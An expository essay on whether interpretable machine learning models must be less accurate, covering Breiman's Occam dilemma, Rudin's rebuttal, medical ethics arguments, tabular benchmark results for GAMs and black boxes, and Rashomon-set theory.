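# Interpretability and accuracy in machine learning: the claimed tradeoff, tested on models alone and on human-machine teams

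## The claim that interpretable models are less accurate

A machine learning model is a formula or procedure that a computer fits to past cases so that it can predict new ones, such as which borrowers will repay or which patients have a disease. Some models are short enough for a person to read, while others combine too many calculations for anyone to follow. Many people believe that readable models must predict less accurately. Researchers call this supposed relationship the accuracy–interpretability tradeoff. It matters most in medicine, lending and criminal justice, where errors do serious harm and people have good reason to ask how a decision about them was made.

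Suppose a bank wants to predict whether applicants will repay a loan. It could use a rule list, which a loan officer reads from the top until a line applies:

1. If the applicant missed a payment in the past year and owes more than half a year's income, refuse.
2. Otherwise, if the applicant has held the same job for three years, lend.
3. Otherwise, if the applicant owes more than a full year's income, refuse.
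4. Otherwise, if the applicant has repaid an earlier loan, lend.
5. Otherwise, refuse.

This is an interpretable model, meaning that a person can read and follow its own structure. Small decision trees are also interpretable, as are models that add up one curve per variable. The bank could instead use an ensemble of 500 large decision trees. Each tree puts the applicant through a branching series of yes-or-no questions and ends in a vote, and the majority vote becomes the prediction. Nobody can keep track of 500 such trees, so the ensemble is a black box, a model whose route from input to output a person cannot follow. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, also counts any proprietary formula as a black box, so even the five-line list would become one if a vendor sold it without disclosing the rules.

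A bank that uses a black box can still give reasons for its decisions by running a separate method on the model afterwards. This produces a post-hoc explanation, for example that the applicant would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The explanation may not match what the model did. Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the model everywhere would itself be the model, so the original would be unnecessary.

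Accuracy can also mean two things. Solo accuracy is the share of cases that a model or a person gets right working alone. Team accuracy is the share decided correctly when a person makes the final decision after seeing the model's output. Suppose that on 1,000 test applications the ensemble alone gets 820 right, the officer alone gets 700, and the officer gets 790 after seeing the ensemble's output. The team is more accurate than the officer alone but less accurate than the ensemble alone. A team shows complementary performance when it does better than either member alone, which here would require more than 820 correct decisions.

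### Breiman's Occam dilemma

The classic statement of the tradeoff is *Statistical Modeling* (2001), in which the Berkeley statistician Leo Breiman divided his profession into two cultures. Data modellers assume that nature follows a fixed form, often a weighted sum of the variables, and estimate the weights. Algorithmic modellers treat nature's process as unknown and choose the function that best predicts cases not used to fit it. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians were data modellers, and he urged them to take up algorithms as well.

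Leo Breiman wrote that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors." He called this conflict the Occam dilemma, after the maxim that simpler is better. He gave a single decision tree an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction, and gave a random forest, the method he preferred, an F for interpretability and an A+ for prediction. To grow a forest, the computer builds perhaps 100 trees on altered copies of the data, lets each tree choose from only a few random variables at each split, and then takes a vote among the trees.

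Breiman supported the grades with measurements. He compared forests with single trees on ten data sets, and the forests made fewer errors on all ten. The single trees came from CART, an algorithm that he and three colleagues had published in 1984. On letters of the alphabet, the forest's error rate was 3.4 per cent and the single tree's was 12.4 per cent. On breast cancer records, the rates were 2.9 and 5.9 per cent. The forest's error rate was only slightly lower on diabetes records, at 24.2 per cent against 25.3 per cent.

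These numbers compare forests with trees grown by one method, CART, which chooses splits one at a time and then prunes, without searching for the best small tree as a whole. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that Breiman mistook the limits of CART for the limits of trees in general. The other simple models he considered were linear. A linear model makes risk rise or fall with age in a straight line, which she thinks is wrong for every medical or criminal justice problem she knows. She grants that he had little choice, because computers at the time could not search for the best small tree, a task that now takes seconds or minutes.

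One of Breiman's own examples complicates both positions. He had records of 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 variables for each. Logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum model for yes-or-no outcomes, made errors on 17.4 per cent of held-back cases and a forest on 12.3 per cent. Breiman then scrambled one variable at a time and found that the forest's error rose most for variables 12 and 17, whereas the regression's weights had suggested that 7 and 11 mattered most. When he ran the regression again on variable 12 alone, its error fell to 15.7 per cent, which closed a third of the gap to the forest. On 155 patients that improvement comes to two or three people, so it is weak evidence about accuracy. But it suggests that a black box can help an analyst find a better simple model, which fits Breiman's advice to go for predictive accuracy first and then try to understand why.

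Bruce Hoadley, who worked on credit scoring at Fair Isaac, objected to the dilemma in a comment on the article. He reported that a readable scorecard had slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights on the same data. Breiman replied that Fair Isaac's algorithm was an exception. Rudin, who recounts the exchange, thinks results like Hoadley's are typical.

### The DARPA chart

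Fifteen years later, in August 2016, DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, invited proposals for a programme on explainable AI. The invitation, DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), asserts an "inherent tension" between predictive accuracy and explainability, with deep learning and decision trees at opposite extremes. It cites no study in support. The next day the programme's manager, David Gunning (2016), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, showed prospective applicants a chart that placed the names of well-known techniques on axes of prediction accuracy and explainability.

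The chart was not based on data. Its axes have no units, the slide mentions no data set or test, and the word "notional" appears beside the explainability label. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program* (Gunning and Aha, 2019) reprinted the chart and called it a "notional graph". In the accompanying sentence, the paper qualified the claim of a tension with "seems to be", but changed the description of decision trees from "less accurate" to "the least accurate".

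Gunning's chart marked the region DARPA hoped to reach by funding techniques that would be easier to explain and still predict well. The agency also planned to test whether explanations helped people. Gunning and Aha describe planned trials in which people do a task with full explanations, with partial ones, with none, and with a standard opaque system. People still came to treat the chart as a description of how accuracy and interpretability are related. The philosopher Sina Fazelpour (2024), in *Disciplining Deliberation*, reprints a version of it as a "widely shared illustration" of the tradeoff.

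### Rudin's reply

Rudin used the chart as an example in a 2019 journal paper, where she called it a myth that interpretable models are necessarily less accurate. She objected in part to unfair comparisons, such as judging interpretable models by setting a 1984 tree algorithm against a 2018 deep network. An analyst can also create a tradeoff by removing parts of a complex model until it predicts badly, but nobody builds a simple model for a real problem that way. For tabular data, meaning rows and columns whose variables make sense on their own, such as income or age, she holds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally once the analyst has prepared the variables well. Later benchmarks have tested that claim on many data sets.

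Her showpiece is a rule list that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three priors. For everyone else it predicts none. An algorithm called CORELS found the list by minimising

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules).

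By setting λ, the analyst chooses explicitly how much additional training error to accept for a shorter list. At λ = 0.01, a further rule is added only if it cuts the training error by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a commercial risk score that American courts use and that needs more than 130 inputs.

COMPAS is a black box because its owner keeps the formula secret, and Rudin herself says that its documentation suggests a model people could read if they were allowed to. A rule list that matches COMPAS shows that 130 inputs were unnecessary, but not that a rule list can match the best complex model. The example is better evidence about what happens in use. If clerks mistype one entry in a hundred, about 73 per cent of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, and a test on clean records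 would not detect the effect of those mistakes.

The other half of Rudin's argument is about how models get made. A benchmark compares algorithms once on fixed data, whereas analysts in a working project fit a model, look at the result, repair the data and fit again. From 2007 Rudin worked on predicting manhole fires and explosions in New York City, using dispatchers' free-text trouble tickets and cable records that went back to the nineteenth century. On any fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent. The larger gains came from showing readable models to power engineers, whose comments exposed errors in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. The most accurate predictors the team found were sparse models, which use only a few variables. Rudin concludes that interpretability raises accuracy in such a project.

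That mechanism is plausible, and it rests on the experience of people who do this work. But Rudin reports no parallel team that tried to repair the same data with a black box and post-hoc tools, and Breiman's hepatitis example shows that an opaque model can also help its makers find something they had missed. Her remark that she has never met a high-stakes problem that needed a black box is also based on one career, though a long and varied one. She concedes that interpretable models can take more computing and more expert time to build.

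How much accuracy is lost by making a model interpretable depends heavily on what counts as interpretable. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, find "no scientific evidence for a general tradeoff" when one considers the whole process of turning data into knowledge. They also accept that shrinking a model almost always reduces its accuracy, particularly when the model becomes extremely small. They define interpretability broadly, as any constraint, suited to the field, that makes a model easier to understand, so the two statements are compatible. A hospital that insists on a score doctors can memorise is imposing a much tighter constraint, and its model may well be less accurate as a result.

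Logic alone guarantees only a weak version of the belief. Fazelpour puts it in terms of sets. Interpretable models are a subset of all the models an analyst could choose, so

lowest error among interpretable models ≥ lowest error among all models.

The best interpretable model can be as accurate as the best model of any kind. Requiring interpretability meaningfully reduces accuracy only when no interpretable model comes within a small margin of the best one, which depends on the data. This comparison also concerns error on the data used for fitting. On new cases, the simpler model can be more accurate if the complex one has fitted noise. *Improving Explanations* (Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2026) still described the existence of the tradeoff as contentious.

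### The dispute in medicine

Medical ethicists have debated what should follow if the tradeoff is real. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, the philosopher Alex John London (2019) argues for accuracy. He points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that how lithium affects mood remains uncertain. He thinks patients care more about whether a treatment works than whether their doctor can explain why. Because a less accurate model puts patients at risk, he calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless it gives patients some benefit in return.

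The word "blanket" matters because London leaves room for a simpler model that brings a demonstrated benefit. The comparison with aspirin is weak in one respect: aspirin was accepted because of its effects on people who took it, whereas a diagnostic model's accuracy on stored cases is measured before any doctor has read the output and decided what to do.

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023) reply in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI* that a more accurate system need not lead clinicians to more accurate decisions, let alone make patients healthier. One reason is algorithm aversion, the tendency of users to reject a system's advice even after seeing it perform well. Experts and people who find the system opaque are especially prone to it. Clinicians may also want something other than the most accurate verdict. In a study the paper cites, some pathologists wanted software only to point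 out suspicious regions of an image, which they would then judge for themselves. And if doctors will not use black boxes, designers have a reason to build interpretable systems even if the doctors' preference is a mere prejudice. Hatherley and colleagues apply London's phrase to the opposite priority, arguing that putting accuracy first in every case may be a lethal prejudice too.

Their case shows that a less accurate model could serve patients better, but they give no example of one that did. They say the outcome will often be uncertain in advance, and they accept that black boxes could bring medicine substantial benefits. They point out that accuracy on stored cases does not guarantee good decisions, but a readable model does not guarantee them either. Rudin, Chen and colleagues similarly note that an interpretable model lets users decide whether to trust it, and that users may decide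 not to.

### Two questions

Fazelpour argues that arguments like London's, at least as people usually read them, treat a loss of accuracy in the model as a loss of accuracy in the decision. The loan officer's case shows how the two can differ. Suppose that, on their own, the ensemble is right on 82 per cent of applications and the rule list on 80. An applicant has just signed a well-paid contract. The officer can see that the rule list ignores the contract and can correct for that. With the ensemble, the officer cannot tell whether some stand-in for the contract has already moved the prediction, and so cannot tell how far to adjust. Rudin describes the same difficulty in court, where COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime and many judges may not know that it does.

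The officer might therefore reach 84 per cent with the rule list and only 81 with the ensemble. The result could as easily be reversed if the list looks sensible and the officer follows it even when it is wrong, or if the officer rejects sound rules. Held-back records can show whether an interpretable model predicts worse alone, but finding out whether the person using it decides worse requires testing people as they make decisions.

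## Benchmarks of models working alone on tabular data

To find out whether a readable model predicts worse, researchers can test models without human users. Suppose a bank has records of 10,000 old loans. The researchers hide 2,000, fit an ensemble of trees and a readable model to the other 8,000, and count how often each model correctly predicts the outcomes of the hidden loans. Testing on hidden loans reveals whether a model has merely fitted noise in the loans it learned from.

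The two models also need to be tuned equally. Most algorithms have settings that an analyst must choose, such as the number of trees or their depth. If researchers try 200 combinations for the ensemble and one for the readable model, the scores partly reflect the extra tuning. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, designed a benchmark that guards against this. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, discarding duplicates, artificial data and tables with no real prediction task behind them. For almost every algorithm, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives, chose among these using only the training records, and scored the chosen version on held-out records. To reduce the effect of chance, they repeated the procedure on 30 different splits of each small data set and nine splits of each larger one.

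TabArena scores predictions of yes-or-no outcomes by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen "yes" case than to a randomly chosen "no" case. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is a perfect ranking. A loan model with an AUC of 0.90 correctly ranks about 90 of every 100 random pairs of a borrower who repaid and one who defaulted.

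### How a generalised additive model works

Breiman's readable competitors were CART trees and straight-line models. Recent benchmarks more often use generalised additive models (GAMs), which Trevor Hastie and Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1986. A GAM gives each variable its own curve and adds up the results. For the bank, it might be

log-odds of repaying = β + f₁(income) + f₂(debt) + f₃(years in current job).

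To get the log-odds, divide the chance of repaying by the chance of defaulting and take the logarithm. A standard formula converts the log-odds back into a probability. The constant β is the starting value for every applicant. The bank can plot each f as a curve that shows how much each value of a variable adds to or subtracts from the log-odds.

Suppose β is 1.4, which corresponds to an 80 per cent chance of repaying. An applicant's income adds 0.3, her debt subtracts 1.1 and her years in the job add 0.2. The total is 0.8, or a 69 per cent chance. The loan officer can see that debt lowered her chance, and can follow the debt curve to find how much less debt would have brought it back to 80 per cent. The curves are the whole model, so this is not a post-hoc explanation.

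Unlike a linear model, a GAM lets the data bend these curves, so risk can fall with age until 40 and then rise. The traditional way to fit the curves is with splines, which are short pieces of curve joined end to end. The computer chooses their shape by minimising

prediction error + λ × roughness.

If θ₁, θ₂, θ₃, … are the heights of a curve at evenly spaced points, a common measure of roughness is the sum of (θₖ₊₂ − 2θₖ₊₁ + θₖ)² over all k. The sum is zero for a straight line and grows with every bend. A large λ therefore gives nearly straight curves, and a small λ lets them follow the data closely.

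An explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a GAM that the computer fits by boosting, which means adding many small corrections in turn:

1. Predict the same log-odds for every applicant.
2. Take one variable, say income, and fit a very small tree that uses income alone to predict the remaining errors.
3. Add a small fraction of that tree's output to the model.
4. Do the same for the next variable, and keep cycling through all the variables.
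5. At the end, add together all the income trees to get the income curve, and likewise for every other variable.

*InterpretML* (Nori, Jenkins and colleagues, 2019), the paper on the standard EBM software, recommends 5,000 rounds and a fraction of 0.01. An EBM may therefore contain as many trees as a random forest. It stays readable because each tree uses only one variable, so thousands of trees on the same variable add up to a single step-shaped curve. The trees in a random forest mix variables, so they can't be combined this way.

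A sum of separate curves cannot express how one variable's effect depends on another. If heavy debt is dangerous only for people with low incomes, for example, adding a debt curve to an income curve cannot capture that. EBMs therefore usually include some pairwise terms, each a surface over two variables that an analyst can view as a coloured map. Statisticians call a GAM with such terms a GA²M. These models still cannot represent patterns that involve three or more variables at once, and *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) identifies data dominated by such patterns as the case where GAMs lose performance in exchange for readability.

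### The pneumonia model

The best-known use of such a model is in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), by Rich Caruana and colleagues. They fitted a GAM with pairwise terms to hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die. A hospital could use these predictions to decide whether to admit a patient or treat them at home.

The team found that the model's asthma term lowered the predicted risk of death, even though asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. The hospitals had treated asthmatic patients as emergencies, often sending them straight to intensive care, and this care worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The pattern in the records was real, but a hospital that used it to send asthmatics home would be withdrawing the care that had kept their death rate low.

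Researchers had found the same pattern in the data in the 1990s, using a rule-learning program. They had also trained a neural network that predicted more accurately than their other models, but they decided against using it on patients because it had presumably learned the asthma pattern too and nobody could tell what else it had learned. With a GAM, an analyst can find the asthma term on a plot and remove or correct it by hand.

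A benchmark would not have caught the model's error of treating asthma as protective. The held-out patients came from the same hospitals as the training patients and received the same kind of care, so the error makes predictions of their deaths more accurate. Correcting the asthma term makes the model safer to use but lowers its score. Accuracy on stored records is therefore an imperfect guide to how well a model would perform, even working alone, once its predictions change who gets treated.

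### How large the gap is

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, ran the most direct test of GAMs against other models. They compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common models on 20 tabular data sets, half with yes-or-no outcomes and half with numerical ones. Two of the common models, linear or logistic regression and single decision trees, are readable. The other five are black boxes: random forests, two kinds of boosted tree ensemble and two kinds of neural network. They searched many settings for each model, which took 68,500 runs, or about 245 per model per data set.

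They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. This refutes the strong claim that a readable model must perform worse. Readable models could still perform worse somewhat more often than they perform better, or be slightly worse on average.

Doohan, Kook and Burke (2025), in *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications*, gathered published comparisons of generalised additive models (GAMs) and neural networks on real tabular data. They modelled how the difference in performance varied with features of the data, such as the number of records and variables. GAMs performed best relative to neural networks on smaller data sets, and for many uses the loss in performance was modest.

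TabArena measures the average loss. Its maintainers keep adding models, and *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the standings of 31 October 2026, when the list had 99 entries. TabArena ranks models by Elo, a chess rating system that gives each competitor one number based on its wins and losses against the others. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91 per cent of data sets. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

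Elo counts wins regardless of their size, so the table also gives TabArena's improvability measure. *TabPFN-3* (2026), a report on one of the competing models, defines it as the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the given model's, averaged over data sets, so lower values are better.

| Model | Type | Elo, all 51 data sets | Elo, 38 classification | Elo, 13 regression | Improvability, all 51 |
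|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | black box, pretrained network | 1,957 | 1,920 | 2,395 | 4.4% |
| CatBoost | black box, boosted trees | 1,400 | 1,400 | 1,521 | 16.7% |
| EBM | interpretable, GAM | 1,254 | 1,302 | 1,150 | 20.6% |
| Random forest | black box, tree ensemble | 1,173 | 1,185 | 1,183 | 22.7% |
| Linear model | interpretable | 988 | 1,070 | 435 | 33.8% |

Classification means predicting a category, such as repay or default, and regression means predicting a number, such as a house price. Every row except the top one is for a weighted average of several tuned versions of the model. This matters slightly for the EBM because an average of regression GAMs is another GAM, but an average of the probabilities from classification GAMs is not exactly a sum of curves. A tuned EBM without this averaging has a rating of 1,220.

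CatBoost, a popular boosted tree ensemble, leads the EBM by 146 points, which means it should win on about 70 per cent of data sets. The margin is small, because the EBM's error, calculated from the improvability figures, is only roughly 5 per cent higher than CatBoost's. For a yes-or-no outcome, error here is 1 minus the AUC, so where CatBoost scores 0.900, the EBM would typically score about 0.895.

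In the same table, whether a gap appears depends on which models are compared. The linear model's error is about 26 per cent higher than CatBoost's, enough to lower a score of 0.900 to 0.874. If linear models were taken to represent all interpretable ones, the tradeoff would look serious. But the EBM, which is also interpretable, rates slightly higher than a random forest, the method to which Breiman gave an A+ for prediction, though the uncertainty ranges of the two ratings overlap.

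The gap is wider in regression, where CatBoost is expected to beat the EBM on 89 per cent of data sets, compared with 64 per cent in classification. But TabArena has only 13 regression data sets, and the EBM's rating on them could plausibly be almost 200 points lower.

TabArena does not fully test Rudin's claim, which concerned data with well-prepared variables. Erickson and colleagues used each data set without first building better variables, and they warn that building them could change the ranking. They also left out tables with more than 250,000 training records, where complex models have the most data to learn from, so the results may understate the advantage of those models.

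### Which interpretable model to use

In *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) compared sixteen interpretable methods on 216 real data sets, with more than 700,000 training runs. Nine of the methods are for regression and seven for classification, so an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which does both, counts twice. The others include linear models, nearest neighbours, ordinary decision trees, an algorithm that searches for the best small tree as a whole, and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits the data.

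In regression, the methods ranked consistently, with EBMs and symbolic regression at the top. In classification, their scores overlapped heavily, the winner changed from one data set to the next, and measurable features of the data, such as its size or how close it was to linear, did not reliably predict which method would win. Methods that search for very compact models also took much longer to train, which Billa and colleagues call an "interpretability tax".

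The study is large, but it included no black-box models, so it cannot measure the tradeoff. Its results do suggest that in regression, an EBM is a reasonable stand-in for interpretable models in general. In classification, a user such as a bank would do better to try several interpretable models and keep the best, so a benchmark that includes only one may overstate how much accuracy is lost by choosing an interpretable model. A fair comparison would also have to use the best of several black-box models.

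Newer GAMs may also be stronger than the EBM. Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GA2Ms*, built one from splines of several resolutions, with a term for every pair of variables. Without tuning, it ranked 11th of 29 models in regression and 7th of 32 in both binary and multiclass classification on TALENT, a benchmark of 300 data sets.

They then tested prediction on cases that differ from the training data. They searched numerical data sets for a connected region of cases that was hard to predict from the rest, trained on the remaining cases, and tested on that region. A bank would face a similar problem if it had lent only to the young and the old and then began lending to the middle-aged. They used LightGBM, another boosted tree ensemble, for comparison and measured performance by R², which is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a model no better than always guessing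 the average.

On 22 data sets, the GAM's score fell by 0.25 less than LightGBM's on average, and it held up better on 18 of them. Two data sets account for most of that difference, which is about 0.10 without them. The regions are artificial, and the team dropped data sets on which both models failed. Still, this is evidence that testing on cases that resemble the training data may understate how well smooth, simple curves do in practice. BeyondArena, a recent benchmark of 142 data sets that includes tests on later time periods, could be used to check this on natural changes, but the 41 methods Cheng and colleagues list for it do not include a GAM.

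### Tabular foundation models

Tabular foundation models have replaced tree ensembles as the most accurate black boxes on tables. A tabular foundation model is a large neural network trained in advance on a great many tables, often artificial ones, to predict new outcomes from a set of examples. The bank gives it the 8,000 old loans with their outcomes, together with a new application, and the network predicts the new loan's outcome in one pass, without adjusting its parameters to the bank's data.

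Kumo-Tabular, at the top of the October standings, should beat an EBM on about 98 per cent of TabArena's data sets and CatBoost on about 96 per cent. The EBM's error is about 20 per cent higher than Kumo-Tabular's, and CatBoost's is about 15 per cent higher. If Kumo-Tabular had an AUC of 0.900, CatBoost would have roughly 0.885 and the EBM 0.880. Most of the gap between the EBM and the best black box is therefore a gap between new black boxes and old ones. But a user who wants the most accurate model available loses about four times as much accuracy by choosing an EBM as the comparison with CatBoost suggests. By November a version of LimiX-2, a rival foundation model, had overtaken Kumo-Tabular and led it by 27 points, according to the figures in *Seldon TFM family* (2026).

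GAMs are less competitive on small data sets than they used to be. Doohan and colleagues found that GAMs were most competitive on small data sets, but their comparison was with neural networks in general. Erickson and colleagues found that foundation models were strongest on small tables.

Some researchers have tried to make the foundation models themselves readable. One of these models, GAMformer, outputs a curve for each variable, so that its predictions come from a GAM. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, took a different route with a system called KernelICL. They started from an existing foundation model, TabICL, and replaced its last stage with a weighted average of past outcomes:

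prediction = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ.

Each y is the outcome of an old case, 1 for repaid and 0 for defaulted. Each w is that case's weight, and the weights add up to 1. The network places old and new cases in an abstract space and gives more weight to old cases near the new one. A loan officer could therefore look up the past borrowers who most influenced a prediction.

On 55 data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, KernelICL had an average accuracy of 82.88 per cent. A single TabICL model reached 83.05 per cent, and the usual version, which averages 32 runs, reached 83.33 per cent. The readable last stage therefore lowered accuracy by 0.17 percentage points compared with the single model and 0.45 points compared with the usual version.

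The officer gets only a limited benefit in return, because the weights in that version spread over the equivalent of about 29 per cent of the training cases. For a bank with 8,000 old loans, each prediction would rest on some 2,300 borrowers. Miftachov and colleagues also tested a version that uses only the five nearest cases, which a person could examine. Its accuracy was 81.28 per cent, nearly 1.8 points below the single TabICL model, so a tradeoff reappears once the explanation is short enough to read.

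The officer also cannot see why the network considers two borrowers similar. Miftachov and colleagues checked whether the similarities it finds make sense. In diabetes records, the five patients nearest to a new one resembled that patient especially closely in blood glucose and body mass index, the main known risk factors. That is reassuring for one data set, but it is an after-the-fact check on a black box. TabICL is also no longer among the best foundation models. It has 1,405 points in TabArena's classification standings, against 1,929 for the leader, LimiX-2, and nobody has shown that a model that strong would lose as little accuracy from the same change.

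### Whether the curves can be trusted and read

A GAM's curves may mislead readers when variables are correlated, a possibility that all these comparisons leave out. Suppose borrowers' total debt and monthly repayments are almost perfectly correlated. One GAM subtracts 1 point for high debt and nothing for high repayments, while another subtracts 2 points for high debt and adds 1 for high repayments. Nearly everyone with high debt also has high repayments, so both models subtract 1 point overall from nearly all the same people and have almost the same accuracy on held-out loans. Yet a loan officer who reads the second model's curves would conclude that high repayments make a borrower safer. An EBM is trained in small steps that alternate between variables, so it tends to split the effect between the two. This avoids such extremes but does not show which variable matters.

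Switching from a GAM to a black box with post-hoc curves does not avoid the problem, because those curves have a related weakness. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, Selbæk and Hammer (2026) studied partial dependence curves, which show a model's average prediction as one variable changes and the others stay as they are. They prove that adding up these curves gives the best possible additive summary of a black box if the variables are independent, and that the guarantee fails if they are not.

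Curves can also show shapes that no data support. Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted their model's curves alongside the number of training cases at each value, and found sharp bends where there were no cases, for example in the effect of one additive on the strength of concrete. They had switched off the penalty on roughness, which may be part of the reason. A reader who saw the curves without the case counts could not tell which bends lacked data.

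Pairwise terms make a model more accurate but harder to interpret. A model with 20 variables and a term for every pair, as in Dimitriadis and colleagues' design, has 190 surfaces as well as 20 curves. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that even a single surface in an EBM is often too irregular for a practitioner to interpret or to check against existing knowledge of the subject. He proposes a GAM in which every surface must be one smooth hill or hollow. On six data sets, its accuracy was comparable to that of GAMs without pairwise terms and close to that of GAMs with unrestricted ones. If Koike is right, part of the EBM's accuracy comes from terms that practitioners often can't interpret or check.

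Benchmarks cannot settle whether the tradeoff exists, because they do not involve people reading the models. Billa and colleagues estimate interpretability from measures such as the size of a tree or the number of variables in a linear model, and they acknowledge that these measures cannot be used to compare different kinds of model. Kruschel and colleagues went further and examined the models' plots, judging them by properties such as smoothness and the number of variables used. But the judges were researchers who knew how generalized additive models (GAMs) work, and loan officers or doctors might find different things easy to understand.

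Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, criticised the practice of declaring a whole class of models interpretable and then looking for its most accurate member. They asked whether all models in such a class are equally interpretable, and whether every use needs the same kind of interpretability. TabArena's EBM and the bank's five-line rule list both belong to classes considered interpretable, but a loan officer could apply the rule list from memory and would need a computer to add up the EBM's curves. Only experiments with users can show how much either model helps them.

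## Mathematical results on when a simple model can match a complex one

Theorists have tried to explain why interpretable models are often nearly as accurate as black boxes on benchmarks. Adding complex models to the candidates can never worsen the best fit to past cases, but it can worsen predictions of new ones, as a small example shows.

Suppose a bank sorts applicants into 100 equally common groups by payment history, occupation and region. Each group has a typical outcome, either repaying or defaulting. Under the simple model's two rules, the bank refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year and lends to everyone else. These rules match the typical outcome in 90 of the 100 groups. The complex model is a table with a separate prediction for each group. The bank has three past loans per group, and the table predicts whichever outcome occurred at least twice. Assume these 300 loans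 are also enough to find the simple model's two rules.

If everyone in a group behaves alike, the table is always right and the rules are right 90 per cent of the time. Now add noise, meaning variation in outcomes that the recorded variables cannot predict. Each borrower has a 20 per cent chance of departing from the group's typical outcome, perhaps because of an illness or an inheritance. The chance that at least two of a group's three loans are untypical is

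3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104,

so the table will have the wrong entry for about 10 groups, just as the rules do.

| Noise | Past loans per group | Table, accuracy on new loans | Two rules, accuracy on new loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 3 | 100% | 90% |
| 20% | 3 | 73.8% | 74.0% |
| 30% | 3 | 61.4% | 66.0% |
| 20% | 11 | 79.3% | 74.0% |

In the second row, the models perform equally well on new loans, although the table fits the past loans much better (84 per cent against 74).

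Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, analyse such cases with a standard formula from learning theory:

error on new cases = approximation error + estimation error.

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error from choosing a worse member of the class because the data are limited. In the second row, the rules have an approximation error of 26 per cent and almost no estimation error, while the table has an approximation error of 20 per cent and an estimation error of about 6 per cent.

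Dziugaite and colleagues treat interpretability as a constraint under which the computer must choose among models that someone has marked as interpretable. The constraint can never reduce approximation error, but it often reduces estimation error. Whether accuracy rises or falls depends on which change is larger. With m training cases, the usual upper limit on estimation error is roughly proportional to √(d/m), where d, the VC dimension, is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way. For the bank's table, d is 100, one case per group. As m grows, the limit approaches zero for both classes, and the model with the lower approximation error becomes more accurate, as the table does once the bank has 11 loans per group.

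### The Rashomon set

This analysis allows any outcome, so an analyst cannot use it to predict what will happen on real data. Lesia Semenova, Cynthia Rudin and Ronald Parr looked for a sign that a good simple model exists, one that analysts could check before finding the model. They started from Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime.

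Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as every model f in a class for which

error of f ≤ lowest error in the class + θ,

where the error is on the training data and the analyst chooses the margin θ. If the best model is wrong on 20 per cent of loans and θ is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 21 per cent. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the whole class that belongs to the set.

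Their main argument treats models as points in a space, where two models are close if they make similar predictions. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model within some distance δ, and that nearby models have nearly equal errors. If distance means the share of applicants on whom two models disagree, the second assumption holds automatically, because models that disagree on 1 per cent of applicants cannot differ in error by more than one percentage point. If 50 non-overlapping balls of radius δ fit inside the Rashomon set, each contains at least one simple model, so the set contains at least 50 good simple models.

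The result depends heavily on the first assumption. If δ is tiny, the best complex model has a simple neighbour that is almost as accurate, however small the Rashomon set is. The size of the set matters when simple models are sparser, because the set is then sure to contain one only if it is large enough to hold a whole ball of radius δ. Semenova and colleagues point to known results on how well some kinds of function approximate others, but they acknowledge that most of their conditions are hard to verify on real data.

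They also prove a version in which the simple models are a random sample of the complex ones. If 1 per cent of 100,000 complex models are good, a sample of 526 is enough for the guarantee to hold with 99 per cent probability. But real ratios are far smaller. In their experiments, a "large" ratio was about 10⁻³⁷ per cent, which would require more than 10³⁹ randomly chosen simple models. With 20 yes-or-no variables, there are fewer than 10¹² full trees of depth three, so this version illustrates the idea but gives no useful guarantee for such trees.

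The experiments covered 38 public data sets. For each, the team estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees of depth seven, with θ set to five percentage points. They also trained five kinds of model, of which logistic regression and CART were the simple ones. Wherever the ratio was large, all five had accuracies within about five points of each other, but they sometimes performed alike when the ratio was small too. The results support the theory only loosely, since a difference of five points could matter to a hospital or a bank.

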